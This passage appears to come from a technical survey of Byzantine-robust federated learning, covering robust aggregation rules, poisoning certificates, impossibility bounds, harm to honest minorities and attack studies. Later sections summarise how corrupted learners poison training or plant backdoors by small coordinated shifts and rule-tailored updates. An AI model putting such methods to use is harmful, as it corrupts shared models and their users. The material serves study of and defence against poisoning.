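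2. The server sorts the parameter vectors into K groups. Starting from a guess, it computes a centre for each group, moves every learner to the group with the nearest centre, and repeats.
3. Each group trains its own model by gradient descent, and the server combines the group's gradients with a robust rule such as the trimmed mean.

K-means, the standard clustering method, uses the plain mean of each group as its centre, so one corrupted learner can ruin the groups. Suppose six honest learners send slopes of 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1, a corrupted learner sends 100, and the first centres are 2 and 4. The corrupted slope joins the group around 4 and pulls its mean to 28. All six honest slopes are now closer to the other centre, so they form one group with a mean of 3.

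Ghosh and colleagues' version, trimmed K-means, finds the geometric median of each group and then averages only the vectors within a fixed distance of it. With a distance of 1, the second centre stays at 4. The corrupted learner still belongs to that group, so the third stage also needs a robust rule.

If the server groups the honest learners correctly, the error in group i's parameters is at most of the order of

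(d/√N) · (f/(Mᵢ + f) + 1/√Mᵢ),

where d is the number of parameters, N is the number of examples per learner and Mᵢ is the number of honest learners in the group. The term f/(Mᵢ + f) allows for the possibility that all f corrupted learners join the same group. The guarantee therefore requires every group to have more than f honest members.

Corrupted learners can easily take over a small group. Suppose 10 of 100 learners are corrupted and the honest ones form groups of 50, 32 and 8. If the corrupted learners send models like those of the smallest group, they outnumber its honest members. People in small groups are therefore the least protected, though they are the most likely to need a model of their own.

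The proofs also require convex losses, groups that are far apart compared with the noise in the learners' models, and a reasonable first guess at the groups. With more than two groups, the share of corrupted learners that trimmed K-means can provably tolerate shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Comparing parameters is also unreliable for neural networks because their hidden units may be in different orders.

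In simulations with 100 learners in five groups, Ghosh and colleagues found that the estimation error was at least 53% higher with ordinary K-means than with robust clustering. In the third stage, the trimmed mean outperformed the plain mean by at least 29%. The simulations began with 60% of the honest learners already in the right group.

The researchers tested the robust method on real data, a Yahoo collection of search queries, where the task was to estimate the average features of each of four groups. Its error was 0.125, compared with 0.256 for K-means followed by plain averaging, although the researchers claim only a gain of at least 33% in the abstract. The test was fairly easy because they had defined the true groups by linking queries that lay close together. The corrupted contributions were also much milder than an attack designed to mislead the clustering, since they were averages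 of unused data with random noise added.

### A shared representation with personal final layers

Learners whose answers differ may still be able to use the same features of the input. In a neural network, the earlier layers compute these features, called the representation, and a final layer, called the head, turns them into an answer. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which learners share the representation but each keeps its own head.

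1. The server sends the current representation to the learners.
2. Each learner fits its own head to its data while holding the representation fixed. It never sends the head to anyone.
3. On a second batch of data, the learner computes the gradient of its loss with respect to the representation. It sends a running average of these gradients.
4. The server combines the contributions with an (f, κ)-robust rule and updates the representation.

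Suppose the true output is 2(x₁ + x₂) for learner A and 4(x₁ + x₂) for learner B, where x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The learners share the feature x₁ + bx₂, and each learner's head is a number that multiplies it. At b = 0, the best heads are 2 and 4. With half the mean squared error as the loss, the gradients for b are −4 and −16, so raising b slightly would reduce both losses. At b = 1, the same heads fit both learners perfectly and both gradients are zero. If the learners also shared the multiplier, its best value would be 3, and their gradients for it would still be 2 and −2.

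In the general case, after T rounds the average squared gradient of the honest loss with respect to the representation is at most of the order of

C/√T + κD/τ,

ignoring logarithms. Here C depends on the starting point and the gradient noise, τ is the number of examples in a batch, and D is the number of parameters in the representation or in one head, whichever is larger. More rounds and more data can make both terms as small as desired. A single shared model has an additional error from the differences between learners' true parameters, which neither can remove.

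The bound has demanding conditions. One representation must suit every honest learner once that learner has the right head, training must start close to that representation, κ must be small enough, and learners must receive new examples in every round. A large network has a large D, so its learners would need very large batches for the bound to be useful.

Toso and colleagues compared their method with robust training of one shared model. Both used nearest-neighbour mixing followed by Krum or the trimmed mean. With 50 honest and 5 Byzantine learners per round, giving each learner its own head raised accuracy by 38.3 to 42.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 18.9 to 22.1 points on FEMNIST. On exam scores from 139 schools, with 20 honest and 5 Byzantine learners per round, it lowered error by 3.5% to 17.7%.

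The CIFAR-10 gain probably overstates the benefit against corruption. Each learner had examples from only two classes, and the researchers measured accuracy on each learner's own data. A personal head can learn to choose between those two classes instead of all ten, so much of the gain over the shared model would probably appear even if every learner were honest. The FEMNIST and school results are more informative because those datasets are naturally divided by writer and school.

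### Votes among models trained on separate data

Models can also stay separate until somebody needs an answer. Levine and Feizi (2020) used this idea in *Deep Partition Aggregation* to protect a classifier against poisoned training examples.

1. A hash function, which turns each example into a number, assigns the example to one of k parts. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so adding or removing one example never moves another. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k.
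2. They train one model on each part. The training must be repeatable, so they sort the examples and fix the random choices.
3. Each model votes on a new input, and the class with the most votes wins. In a tie, the class with the smaller index number wins.

Adding or removing one training example changes one part and therefore at most one vote. If that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by two. An attacker therefore needs a certain number of changes to alter the answer, and the votes show how many. The guaranteed number of harmless changes is

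⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t)/2⌋,

where t is 1 if the runner-up has the smaller index and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. With more than two classes, the runner-up is the class that gives the lowest result.

Suppose 100 models vote 60 to 40 for cat over dog. If ten votes switch from cat to dog, the vote is tied, and the class with the smaller index wins. If that class is cat, the prediction stays the same, so the certificate covers 10 insertions or deletions. If it is dog, the tenth switch changes the prediction, so the certificate covers only 9. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, which may affect different parts. The certificate therefore covers 5 altered examples in the first case and 4 in the second.

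The certificate also works when the data are already poisoned. Someone who sees the 60–40 vote for cat and knows that an attacker inserted at most 9 examples can conclude that the clean data would have given the same answer. Unlike a bound on the error in the parameters, this guarantee applies to one particular answer and makes no assumption about what the poisoned examples look like.

More parts allow larger certificates, up to about k/2, but leave less data for each model. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the largest number of insertions or deletions for which at least half of the test images have a correct, certified answer.

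| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

On MNIST, voting makes up for most of the weakness of the separate models. On CIFAR-10, splitting the data into more parts lowers accuracy so much that the certificate also shrinks. Nine images are also very few in a training set of 50,000.

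The results are much better if the attacker can only change labels, because every model can then learn features from all the images without their labels, and only the labels need to be divided among the models. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, the vote reached 89.0% accuracy, and for at least half of the test images its answer was correct and certified to withstand 392 changed labels.

A certificate guarantees only that the answer won't change, so a wrong answer can have a large certificate too. It doesn't cover an attacker who alters the test image or the votes. Even without an attacker, a mistake that affects every part, such as all annotators misreading a labelling guideline, can exceed the certified number of changes.

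### Votes among groups of learners

A certificate that counts examples is of little use in federated learning, because one corrupted learner can poison all of its data. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore divides learners, instead of examples, into groups. The server assigns each learner to a group by hashing its user ID, each group trains a model with any federated method, and the models vote. A corrupted learner can affect only its own group's vote, even if it is Byzantine. A 60–40 vote certifies the prediction against 10 or 9 corrupted learners, depending on the same tie rule.

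The groups can overlap. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains, a certificate only requires that each poisoned example affect a limited number of models. A second version of FLCert draws overlapping groups of learners at random. Since 100 learners can form about 17 trillion groups of ten, the server trains models for only a sample of the groups, so its certificates hold with high probability rather than certainty.

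Cao and colleagues tested FLCert by dividing the MNIST images evenly among 1,000 learners and splitting the learners into 500 separate groups. With 100 corrupted learners, its certified accuracy was 81%, meaning that at least 81% of test images would be classified correctly under any attack by those learners. To certify an image against 100 corrupted learners, the winning class needs a lead of at least 200 votes out of 500. Leads this large are possible on handwritten digits, even though each model was trained on only about 120 images, but the CIFAR-10 results suggest that leads would be much smaller on harder tasks.

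Training need not require more work from learners than usual, because each one helps to train only one model. However, every answer requires running all 500 models, which takes a lot of computation. The certificate also counts each user ID as a separate learner, so a certificate against 100 corrupted learners doesn't cover an attacker who can register 200 accounts.

Voting can also override honest learners with unusual data, as the median does. If only one learner has pictures of tuk-tuks, only one group's model can recognise them, and the other 499 models outvote it. The certificate may then guarantee the wrong answer. FLCert's separate models defend against corruption but don't preserve differences between learners.

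### Combining probabilities when some models lie

Some owners already have trained models and let others query them. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) studies a server that sends each query to n models and combines the class probabilities they return. Up to f of the models may give false answers, and which models do so can change from query to query.

A robust average of the probabilities can be almost right and still give the wrong class. If the honest average is (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and the server computes (0.49, 0.50, 0.01), the two vectors are only 0.014 apart, but the answer has changed. The guarantee therefore depends on the margin, which is the gap between the two largest probabilities in the average of all models' true outputs. For the trimmed mean, the answer is safe if the margin is at least

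2(√(κn/(n − f)) + √(f/(n − f))) · σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the models' true probabilities for the class on which they disagree most. With 17 models, 4 of them corrupted, the required margin is about 5.6σ. If σ is 0.1, the leading class must be ahead by 0.56. If σ is above 0.18, the required margin exceeds 1 and the guarantee covers no answer at all. Heterogeneous learners can easily disagree that much.

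Dhasade and colleagues also train a small neural network to combine the models' answers. It transforms each model's probabilities, takes a trimmed mean of the results, and converts that mean into a final answer. During training, the server repeatedly picks some models at random, changes their outputs to cause as much error as possible, and adjusts the network to answer correctly anyway.

With 4 of 17 models corrupted on unevenly divided CIFAR-10, the lowest accuracy across six attacks was 24.6% for the plain mean, 27.2% for the trimmed mean and 48.2% for the trained network. The network needs labelled examples, so the server kept 10% of the training data for this purpose. It therefore has the same weakness as other methods that test models against trusted data. If the server's examples are unrepresentative, the network could learn to ignore the wrong models.

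### Trust based on nearby examples

A vote gives every model equal weight, although some models may be much more accurate on a particular input. In *Test-Time Collective Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Guo and colleagues (2021) let the learners set the weights themselves for each new input, without a server that holds labelled data.

1. Each learner finds the examples in its own data that are most similar to the input.
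2. It asks the other learners' models for predictions on those examples, keeping the correct answers to itself, and computes each model's mean squared error. It does the same for its own model.
3. It assigns trust to each model in proportion to one divided by that error, so that the trust it gives adds up to 1.
4. Every learner predicts the answer for the new input. Each then replaces its prediction with the trust-weighted average of everyone's predictions, and they repeat this step until they agree.

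Suppose learner A predicts 2 and learner B predicts 6.5. On A's nearby examples, A's model has an error of 4 and B's has an error of 1, so A assigns a trust of 0.2 to itself and 0.8 to B. On B's examples the errors are 9 and 1, so B assigns 0.1 to A and 0.9 to itself. After one exchange the predictions are 5.6 and 6.05, and with further exchanges both settle at 6. This is the average of the original predictions with weights of 1/9 for A and 8/9 for B.

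With enough data, the final weights become inversely proportional to the models' true errors near the input. These weights are the best possible if the models are unbiased and their errors are independent. The proof assumes that a given input has the same distribution of correct answers for every learner, so it covers learners who have seen different inputs, like the two who fitted lines to different parts of y = x², but not learners who disagree about what "sick" means.

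In a simulation with five learners, each fitting a linear model to its own part of a curve, the method's squared error was more than 50 times lower than that of equal weights. The improvement on real data varied: with one kind of linear model, equal weights gave a 96% higher error on a dataset of computer activity, but less than 1% higher on one about the release years of songs. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also found that the method did as well as or better than weights based on additional validation data. However, it requires every learner to search its data and query every other model for each new input.

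The procedure gives little protection against corrupted learners. Suppose every honest learner gives a corrupted one a trust of only 0.1, while the corrupted learner gives itself 0.99. The corrupted learner's final weight is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%, because the honest learners keep moving towards its prediction and it hardly moves towards theirs. A corrupted learner could also answer the test queries accurately and give a false prediction only for the new input.

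Mendler-Dünner and colleagues check how much the answer depends on any one learner by recomputing it without each learner in turn. A large change means the answer depends heavily on the omitted learner, who may be an attacker or the only expert. Two corrupted learners who send the same prediction and trust each other can largely avoid detection, because when one is removed the other still controls the answer.

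## Whether honest disagreement can be told apart from corruption

Suppose five learners report 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, and the server is told that one is corrupted. If the 10 is false, the mean of the honest reports is 0. If one of the zeros is false, it is 2.5. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so it has to give the same answer, and every answer is at least 1.25 away from one of the two means.

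| Answer | Error if the 10 is false | Error if a 0 is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (median or trimmed mean) | 0 | 2.5 |
| 1.25 (midpoint) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 (plain mean) | 2 | 0.5 |

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training has the same problem. In their proof, most learners' data favour one model, while a share f/n of the learners favour another. In one scenario everybody is honest. In the other, the unusual learners are corrupted and behave as if they had such data. The server can't tell the scenarios apart, so in at least one of them the squared gradient of the honest loss at its final model is at least

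f G²/(4n).

Longer training doesn't lower this bound, because a learner with unusual data and a learner that invents such data both keep sending the same kind of gradient. Checking the learners' software doesn't help either, because a corrupted learner can run the correct program on false data. Since nobody is corrupted in one of the scenarios, guarding against corruption can also reduce accuracy when every learner is honest.

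The argument concerns the worst case. An operator who has reason to think one case is more likely can do better on average. If the operator thinks there is a 90% probability that the report of 10 is honest, the answer with the lowest expected squared error is 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25. The operator must base that probability on something other than the five reports, such as knowing that one clinic treats unusual patients.

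### The limit of one half

If half of the learners are corrupted, even perfect agreement among the honest ones doesn't help. Suppose two of four learners report 0 and the other two report D. Either pair may be the honest one, so any answer may be wrong by at least D/2, and the corrupted pair can make D arbitrarily large. Allouah and colleagues credit Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021) with the general result that no method can give a meaningful guarantee when half or more of the learners are corrupted.

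With fewer corrupted learners, the unavoidable error depends on how much the honest learners differ. Suppose n − f learners report 0 and f report D. An (f, κ)-robust rule must return 0, because the learners reporting 0 might be all the honest ones, in which case the honest spread is zero. But if the f learners reporting D are honest and f of the others are corrupted, the honest mean is fD/(n − f). The rule's squared error is then f/(n − 2f) times the honest spread, so no rule can have a smaller κ. With the five reports, the squared error is 6.25 and the spread is 18.75, so the ratio is 1/3.

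The bound of Shi and colleagues, a gradient of size proportional to √κ · G, describes the worst rule with a given κ, so a particular rule may do better. The lower bound of Karimireddy and colleagues applies to every method that doesn't know which learners are honest, so no such method can beat it on every problem.

### When few honest learners are informed

Allouah and colleagues proved that the limit falls below one half when honest gradients can move further apart as the average gradient grows, which is what B measures. If the average honest loss is strongly convex with smallest curvature μ, a method can guarantee a final loss within ε of the minimum only if

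f/n < 1/(2 + B²) and ε ≥ f G² / (8μ(n − (2 + B²)f)).

The breakdown point is therefore 1/(2 + B²). With 20 learners and B² = 2, the smallest error that any method can guarantee is G²/(48μ) for two corrupted learners and six times as large, G²/(8μ), for four. With five, a quarter of the total, no method can guarantee any bound on the error.

The proof uses three groups of learners with simple losses.

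- f learners have the loss (α/2)‖θ − z‖², which is lowest at z.
- n − 2f learners have the loss ‖θ‖²/(2K), which is lowest at 0 but almost flat when K is large.
- f learners have the loss (α/2)‖θ‖², which is lowest at 0.

Either the f learners who favour z or the f learners with the steep loss around 0 are corrupted. If those who favour z are honest, the best honest model is close to z, because the flat losses hardly affect it. If they are corrupted, the best honest model is 0. The server receives the same losses in both cases, so its error in one of them grows with ‖z‖². B limits how much the steepness of the losses may differ, and G limits how far z may be from 0. Once f/n reaches 1/(2 + B²), K can be arbitrarily large. The distance from 0 to z can then grow with K without breaking either limit, so the possible error has no bound.

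In the simplest version, three of five learners have no information about θ, so their losses are completely flat. Of the other two, one has data that favour θ = z and the other has data that favour θ = 0. One of these two is corrupted, but the losses are not enough to tell which. Only one of the four honest learners has a nonzero gradient, so the spread of their gradients is three times the squared norm of the average. This gives G = 0 and B² = 3, so the breakdown point is 1/5, which equals the share of corrupted learners.

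In examples of this kind, 1/(1 + B²) is the share of honest learners who have any information about θ. The guarantee ends when there are as many corrupted learners as informed honest ones. If five of 20 learners are corrupted and B² = 2, only five of the 15 honest learners might be informed, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

More than one pair of values for G and B can describe the same learners, so the breakdown point isn't a fixed property of a dataset. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that over a limited range of θ, a larger G can always make up for a smaller B. In the example with five learners, the error beyond the breakdown point is unbounded only because z can be anywhere. If both z and the server's answer had to lie between −10 and 10, no answer could be wrong by more than 20.

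Robust gradient descent would reach the breakdown point exactly if its rule had the smallest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), because the condition κB² < 1 then becomes f/n < 1/(2 + B²). Allouah and colleagues knew of no such rule. Gaucher and colleagues later proved κ = 2f/(n − 3f) for a rule related to centred clipping. With this κ, 20 learners and B² = 2, the guarantee holds for up to two corrupted learners. The impossibility result starts at five, so neither result covers three or four.

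### Experiments near the limit

Allouah and colleagues tested robust training on a small regression dataset with seven honest and three Byzantine learners. Each honest learner held a single data point, so their data differed as much as possible. The server used nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean. Training succeeded under four attacks, including reversed gradients and copies of an honest learner's gradient. Theories that assume a uniform bound on the spread could not explain this result.

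The task was easier than the worst case in one respect, because no honest learner had the flat loss that the impossibility proof requires. The loss included a penalty on large parameters, which gave it a curvature of at least about 0.38 in every direction.

With 20 honest learners on the same dataset, the researchers compared the observed error with their theoretical upper bound as they added Byzantine learners. The two followed similar curves on a logarithmic scale. But once more than a quarter of the learners were Byzantine, the bound exceeded the initial loss, so it no longer guaranteed any progress. They attribute this to loose constants in the proof.

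In another experiment with handwritten digits, ten honest learners each had images of only one digit, and between one and nine Byzantine learners sent reversed gradients. The server combined nearest-neighbour mixing with Krum, the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median. All four combinations failed once the Byzantine share exceeded a quarter, which happened when a fourth Byzantine learner raised it from 23% (3 of 13) to 29% (4 of 14).

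Allouah and colleagues present the breakdown point as the first formal explanation for such early failures. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't show that every method would fail that early. All four combinations used the same mixing step, and the exact value of B for this task is unknown.

### What larger batches can remove

For regression, Toso and colleagues replace the condition κB² < 1 with a requirement for more data. As in their analysis of the spread, each learner draws τ new examples in every round, from inputs that vary equally in all directions. Once τ is large enough, the average of ‖∇L_H‖² over T rounds is, with high probability, at most of the order of

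Δ/T + (κ + ω²/|H|)Γ + (κ + 1/|H|)E/τ.

Γ is again the disagreement between honest learners' true parameters, Δ and ω² are defined as before, and E depends on the noise in the data and the number of parameters.

Under these assumptions, if fewer than half of the learners are corrupted, any rule with a finite κ works, but a rule with a larger κ needs larger batches. For example, the coordinate-wise median, whose proven κ is 5.1 when 10% of learners are corrupted, needs batches about five times as large as a rule whose κ is well below 1.

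This doesn't contradict the breakdown point of 1/(2 + B²), because the assumption about inputs excludes the losses used to prove it. That proof needs some learners with steep losses and others with nearly flat ones. If every learner's inputs vary equally in all directions, all the losses are equally steep, and B reflects only sampling error. Larger batches remove that error, but they provide no information about a direction in which a learner's inputs never vary.

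The remaining error is κΓ. Suppose 20 learners have unlimited data, four of them may be corrupted, and each honest learner sends the true slope for its own data. The server receives a slope of 4 from twelve learners and a slope of 2 from eight. The honest average is 3 if the four corrupted learners are among the twelve, and 3.5 if they are among the eight. The server receives the same slopes in both cases, so any answer it gives is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them, even without sampling noise.

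Most of the honest learners' error in this example comes from using one slope for two kinds of data, not from corruption. If the honest average is 3, a shared slope of 3 has an average squared distance of 1 from the honest learners' own slopes. If corruption moves the shared slope to 3.25, that distance rises to only 1.06.

### Redundancy and exact recovery

If f of the n learners are corrupted, the server can recover the best honest model exactly only if the honest learners' data overlap enough. The corrupted learners can pick any n − 2f honest learners and send losses that are lowest at that subset's best model. Together with the subset, they form a group of n − f learners that agree on a model and could be the honest ones. To be right whichever group is honest, the server needs the subset's best model to also be the best model for all the honest learners.

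If up to f of n learners may be corrupted, exact recovery requires every group of n − 2f honest learners to have the same best model as all the honest learners together. With five learners, one of them corrupted, any three of the four honest learners must have the same best model as all four. Gupta and Vaidya (2020) study this kind of overlap and call it redundancy.

Approximate redundancy is more realistic. If the honest learners report 9, 10, 10 and 11, the mean of any three is between 9.67 and 10.33, so a corrupted learner can make only a narrow range of answers plausible. If they report 0, 0, 0 and 10, the mean of any three is either 0 or 3.33, which is a wider range. Learners that draw from the same distribution become more redundant as their samples grow.

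A more flexible model can also create redundancy. If learners have enough points from y = x² and fit parabolas instead of straight lines, the honest ones all find the same parabola. The median of all the learners' parameters is then exactly right as long as most learners are honest.

Karimireddy and colleagues apply the same idea to large neural networks. If one model minimises every honest learner's loss, all honest gradients are zero at that model, so G = 0. As training approaches that model, the honest learners agree more closely, and the error a robust rule can make shrinks. The researchers proved that training can reach a zero gradient in this case if B² is small enough for the share of corrupted learners. In an experiment, B² fell when they made a digit-recognising network wider.

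However, G = 0 doesn't guarantee redundancy. In the earlier example with inputs 1 and 0, the two honest learners don't conflict, but only one has any information about θ. If a single corrupted learner contradicts the informed one, the server has no other source to show which is right. More than f honest learners must hold each piece of information, which matches the requirement of 2f + 1 sources for combining beliefs.

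Conflicting labels for the same input keep G above zero in any network, however large. When many models fit all the honest training data, corrupted learners may still influence which one training reaches. These models can behave very differently on new inputs, so a zero training gradient doesn't rule out harm.

A server that holds all the training data can deliberately give several learners the same data. Karimireddy and colleagues mention training in a public cloud and on volunteers' computers as examples. If the server gives the same batch to 2f + 1 learners, at least f + 1 of them return the correct gradient, so it can accept the majority's result. This makes corruption easy to recognise but requires 2f + 1 times as much computation. The method is impossible when learners must keep their data private.

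### Learners that copy an honest one

A corrupted learner can bias the result without sending anything unusual. If it copies an honest learner, that learner's data count twice. Suppose four honest learners report −1, −1, 1 and 1, and a fifth copies one of the positive reports. The mean moves from 0 to 0.2, and the median moves from 0 to 1. Copying does little harm when learners have similar data, because giving one of them extra weight hardly changes the result.

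Karimireddy and colleagues tested this with 25 learners, five of which copied the same honest learner. The table shows the percentage of handwritten digits classified correctly. In the columns for different data, each honest learner had images of only one or two digits.

| Rule | Similar data | Different data | Different data, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.20 | 92.73 | 92.67 |
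| Centred clipping | 93.16 | 91.53 | 92.56 |
| Geometric median | 92.92 | 78.93 | 91.17 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.80 | 64.27 | 78.60 |
| Krum | 90.36 | 37.33 | 53.15 |

The plain average was the most accurate rule in all three settings. If f learners copy one honest learner, the average moves only f/n of the way from the honest mean to that learner, which here is a fifth. The medians and Krum can move much further because they follow the contributions that look most typical, and copies make one honest learner look typical. Bucketing helped the robust rules because it mixed the copies with other contributions before the rules compared them.

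A server that can't see the learners' data could look for identical contributions, but it wouldn't know which learner made the original. If the copy were slightly altered, the two contributions would look like the work of honest learners with similar data. Gauntlet can detect copying only because its validator assigns each peer its own text and can check whether the peer's update fits that text especially well.

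### Honest minorities

A rule that guards against f colluding learners must treat any f learners with unusual data as possibly corrupted. Suppose 17 of 20 honest learners report 0 and three report 10, so the honest mean is 1.5. A trimmed mean with f = 3 drops the three highest and three lowest reports and returns 0. With f = 2, it keeps one of the 10s and returns about 0.63. Setting f higher than necessary therefore makes the result less accurate, and this harms small groups most.

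Overall accuracy can hide a model's failure to recognise rare kinds of data. In the test by Karimireddy and colleagues, no contributor was corrupted, but the models trained with Krum and the two medians learned only two or three kinds of digit. The researchers had made each digit about half as common as the one before in both the training and test sets, so the most common digit had about 500 times as many training images as the rarest. A model that recognised only the two most common digits would score about 75% on the test set, and one that recognised the three most common would score about 87%.

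The coordinate-wise median's 80.36% and Krum's 89.90% are therefore what one would expect from models that fail to recognise most of the ten digits. With bucketing, the scores rose to 95.59% for the coordinate-wise median, 93.27% for Krum and 97.34% for the geometric median. Bucketing clearly helped the models recognise some of the rarer digits. But a model that recognised only the five most common digits could score about 97%, so most of these scores don't show that the models recognised the rarest ones too. Separate accuracy figures for each digit would show whether they did.

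Robust rules can even select corrupted learners over honest ones. In another test, a few of 20 learners had wrong labels, and Krum without bucketing almost always selected an update from one of them. These learners had images of every digit, while each honest learner had images of only one or two digits, so the corrupted learners' updates were probably more typical than any honest learner's, despite the wrong labels.

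These experiments, like the similar ones by Peng and colleagues, use digits to represent minorities. They show that robust rules can exclude honest learners with rare data, but not how often this happens to real groups, such as patients with a rare disease.

### What each position can answer

Robust rules don't identify the corrupted learner, so they are most useful when the operator has good reason to believe that honest learners are alike. If the reports are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, the median is 0, and the 10 has no influence even if it is honest.

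Trusted data can settle the question because they would differ between the two cases. Suppose the server has 400 trusted observations with a standard deviation of 10, drawn from the honest learners' combined population. Their average has a standard error of 0.5, so the server can easily tell whether the honest mean is 0 or 2.5. It can then use the learners' reports to get a more precise estimate than the trusted data alone would give. With 25 observations, the standard error is 2, and the server would often choose wrongly.

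Representative trusted data also remove the limit of one half, because the server can use them to tell which of two equally large groups is right. But if the trusted data leave out the fifth learner's kind of case, the server would reject that learner's honest value of 10, and collecting more data of the same kind would only make the server more confident in the mistake.

Taking the mean of all the reports avoids having to decide who is honest. If no report can be above 10, the mean's largest possible error in this example is 2, compared with 2.5 for the median. The mean loses this advantage if false reports can be arbitrarily large.

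Beliefs show how much evidence lies behind each report, although a corrupted learner can claim to be certain. If three of the zeros come from learners who have no relevant data, their beliefs will be vague, and the server won't count them as evidence against the 10. That leaves one informed learner on each side, and the server still can't tell which is corrupted. The impossibility proof holds even if the server has every learner's complete loss, so describing the evidence more fully can't remove the limit.

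If learners don't need a common answer, they can keep several models and avoid having to decide whether an unusual report is honest or corrupted. The four learners who report 0 can share one model, and the learner who reports 10 can have its own. If the 10 is false, it harms nobody else. If it is honest, that learner gets a model that fits its data but no help from the others. A corrupted learner that reports 0 and joins the larger group raises the same problem there, but the honest learners in that group disagree less, so corruption is harder to hide.

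## How hostile contributors are in practice

The unavoidable error from corruption grows with f, so an operator has to decide how many corrupted learners to prepare for and what they might do. Laboratory experiments often test attacks in which a fifth of the learners are corrupted. That is 20 of 100 machines in a data centre, but 200 million of a billion phones.

### Small changes in the same direction

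In 2019, several groups showed that corrupted learners could defeat robust rules without sending anything that looked unusual. In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) had the corrupted learners shift every parameter slightly, all in the same direction and within the range in which honest learners normally differ. The attackers didn't need to see any honest updates, because all learners drew their data from the same distribution and the attackers could estimate the normal range from their own data.

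Honest learners also deviate from the average, but in different directions, so their deviations mostly cancel, while the corrupted ones add up over many rounds. Krum is especially vulnerable because it adopts a single contribution, and it can pick a corrupted one because these lie close to one another and not far from the centre.

The table shows results in per cent for a small network that reached 59.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack. In the first test, 20% of the learners were corrupted and tried to lower overall accuracy. In the second, 24% were corrupted and tried to plant a backdoor. The Bulyan rule uses Krum to select several contributions and then, for each parameter, averages the values nearest the median.

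| Rule | Accuracy after the first attack | Accuracy with the backdoor | Success of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | about 43 | 59.1 | 7.3 |
| Trimmed mean | about 33 | 55.6 | 80.7 |
| Bulyan | about 29 | 51.9 | 84.3 |
| Krum | about 20 | 52.5 | 95.1 |

The paper's figures for the losses in the first test, 28% to 66%, must be relative, because accuracy can't fall by 66 points from 59.6%. The table converts them on that basis. Krum lost a third of its accuracy when only 5% of the learners were corrupted.

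The plain average did best in both tests because the honest learners diluted the shift. Baruch and colleagues warn against relying on this, since the attackers could have one learner ruin the average by sending a very large update. In another test, on MNIST, a stronger version of the backdoor worked every time under plain averaging, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at 95.6%.

These attacks are consistent with the proofs for robust rules. An (f, κ)-robust rule may still have a squared error of up to κ times the honest spread, and the attackers push that error in the same direction every round. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, pointed out that keeping the combined gradient within a set distance of the true gradient doesn't guarantee that it points in a useful direction. Suppose four honest learners report gradients of −1, 0, 1 and 2 for one parameter, and three corrupted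 learners report −0.5. The honest mean is 0.5. The median of all seven reports is −0.5, which lies within the honest range but moves the parameter in the wrong direction.

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks tailored to particular rules for combining models. In the main tests, 20 of 100 learners were corrupted and the honest learners' data were moderately uneven. The attackers knew either only the corrupted learners' models or every learner's model. The next table shows the error rates, in per cent, of neural networks on handwritten digits and on images of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer.

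| Data | Rule | No attack | Wrong labels | Tailored attack, own models known | Tailored attack, all models known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Krum | 11 | 10 | 75 | 77 |
| Digits | Trimmed mean | 6 | 7 | 14 | 23 |
| Digits | Median | 6 | 16 | 28 | 32 |
| Tissue | Krum | 29 | 43 | 73 | 81 |
| Tissue | Trimmed mean | 17 | 37 | 69 | 69 |
| Tissue | Median | 17 | 17 | 57 | 63 |

Wrong labels usually did much less harm than the tailored attacks, so testing a rule only against wrong labels can make it look safer than it is. The share of corrupted learners also mattered a good deal. Fang and colleagues found that their attacks became effective when more than about 10% to 15% of the learners were corrupted.

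### Corrupted phones in a large population

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) argue that an attacker could hardly reach such a share in a large deployment. Two of the four worked at Google, which uses federated learning for its phone keyboard. The table compares the settings they found in earlier research on untargeted attacks, which try to lower overall accuracy, with those they consider practical.

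| | Earlier research | Many devices | A few organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 50 to 100 | 1,000 to 10 billion | 2 to 100 |
| Taking part in each round | all | a small fraction | all |
| Corrupted, with false data only | 20% to 50% | up to 0.1% | possible among their users |
| Corrupted, with arbitrary updates | 20% to 50% | up to 0.01% | considered impractical |

The practical limits on the share of corrupted devices come from descriptions of production systems and discussions among experts, not from a count of actual cases. The limit is lower for arbitrary updates than for false data fed to an unmodified program, because sending arbitrary updates is harder: the attacker has to break into a device's software and keep control of it during training.

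Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that each phone costs an attacker about $25. For an app with a billion installations, a quarter of the phones would cost over $6 billion. Even 0.01%, or 100,000 phones, would cost $2.5 million, before the cost of breaking into them, avoiding detection and keeping up with changes to the app. The researchers add that engineers with this much access could make money more directly, for instance by stealing passwords.

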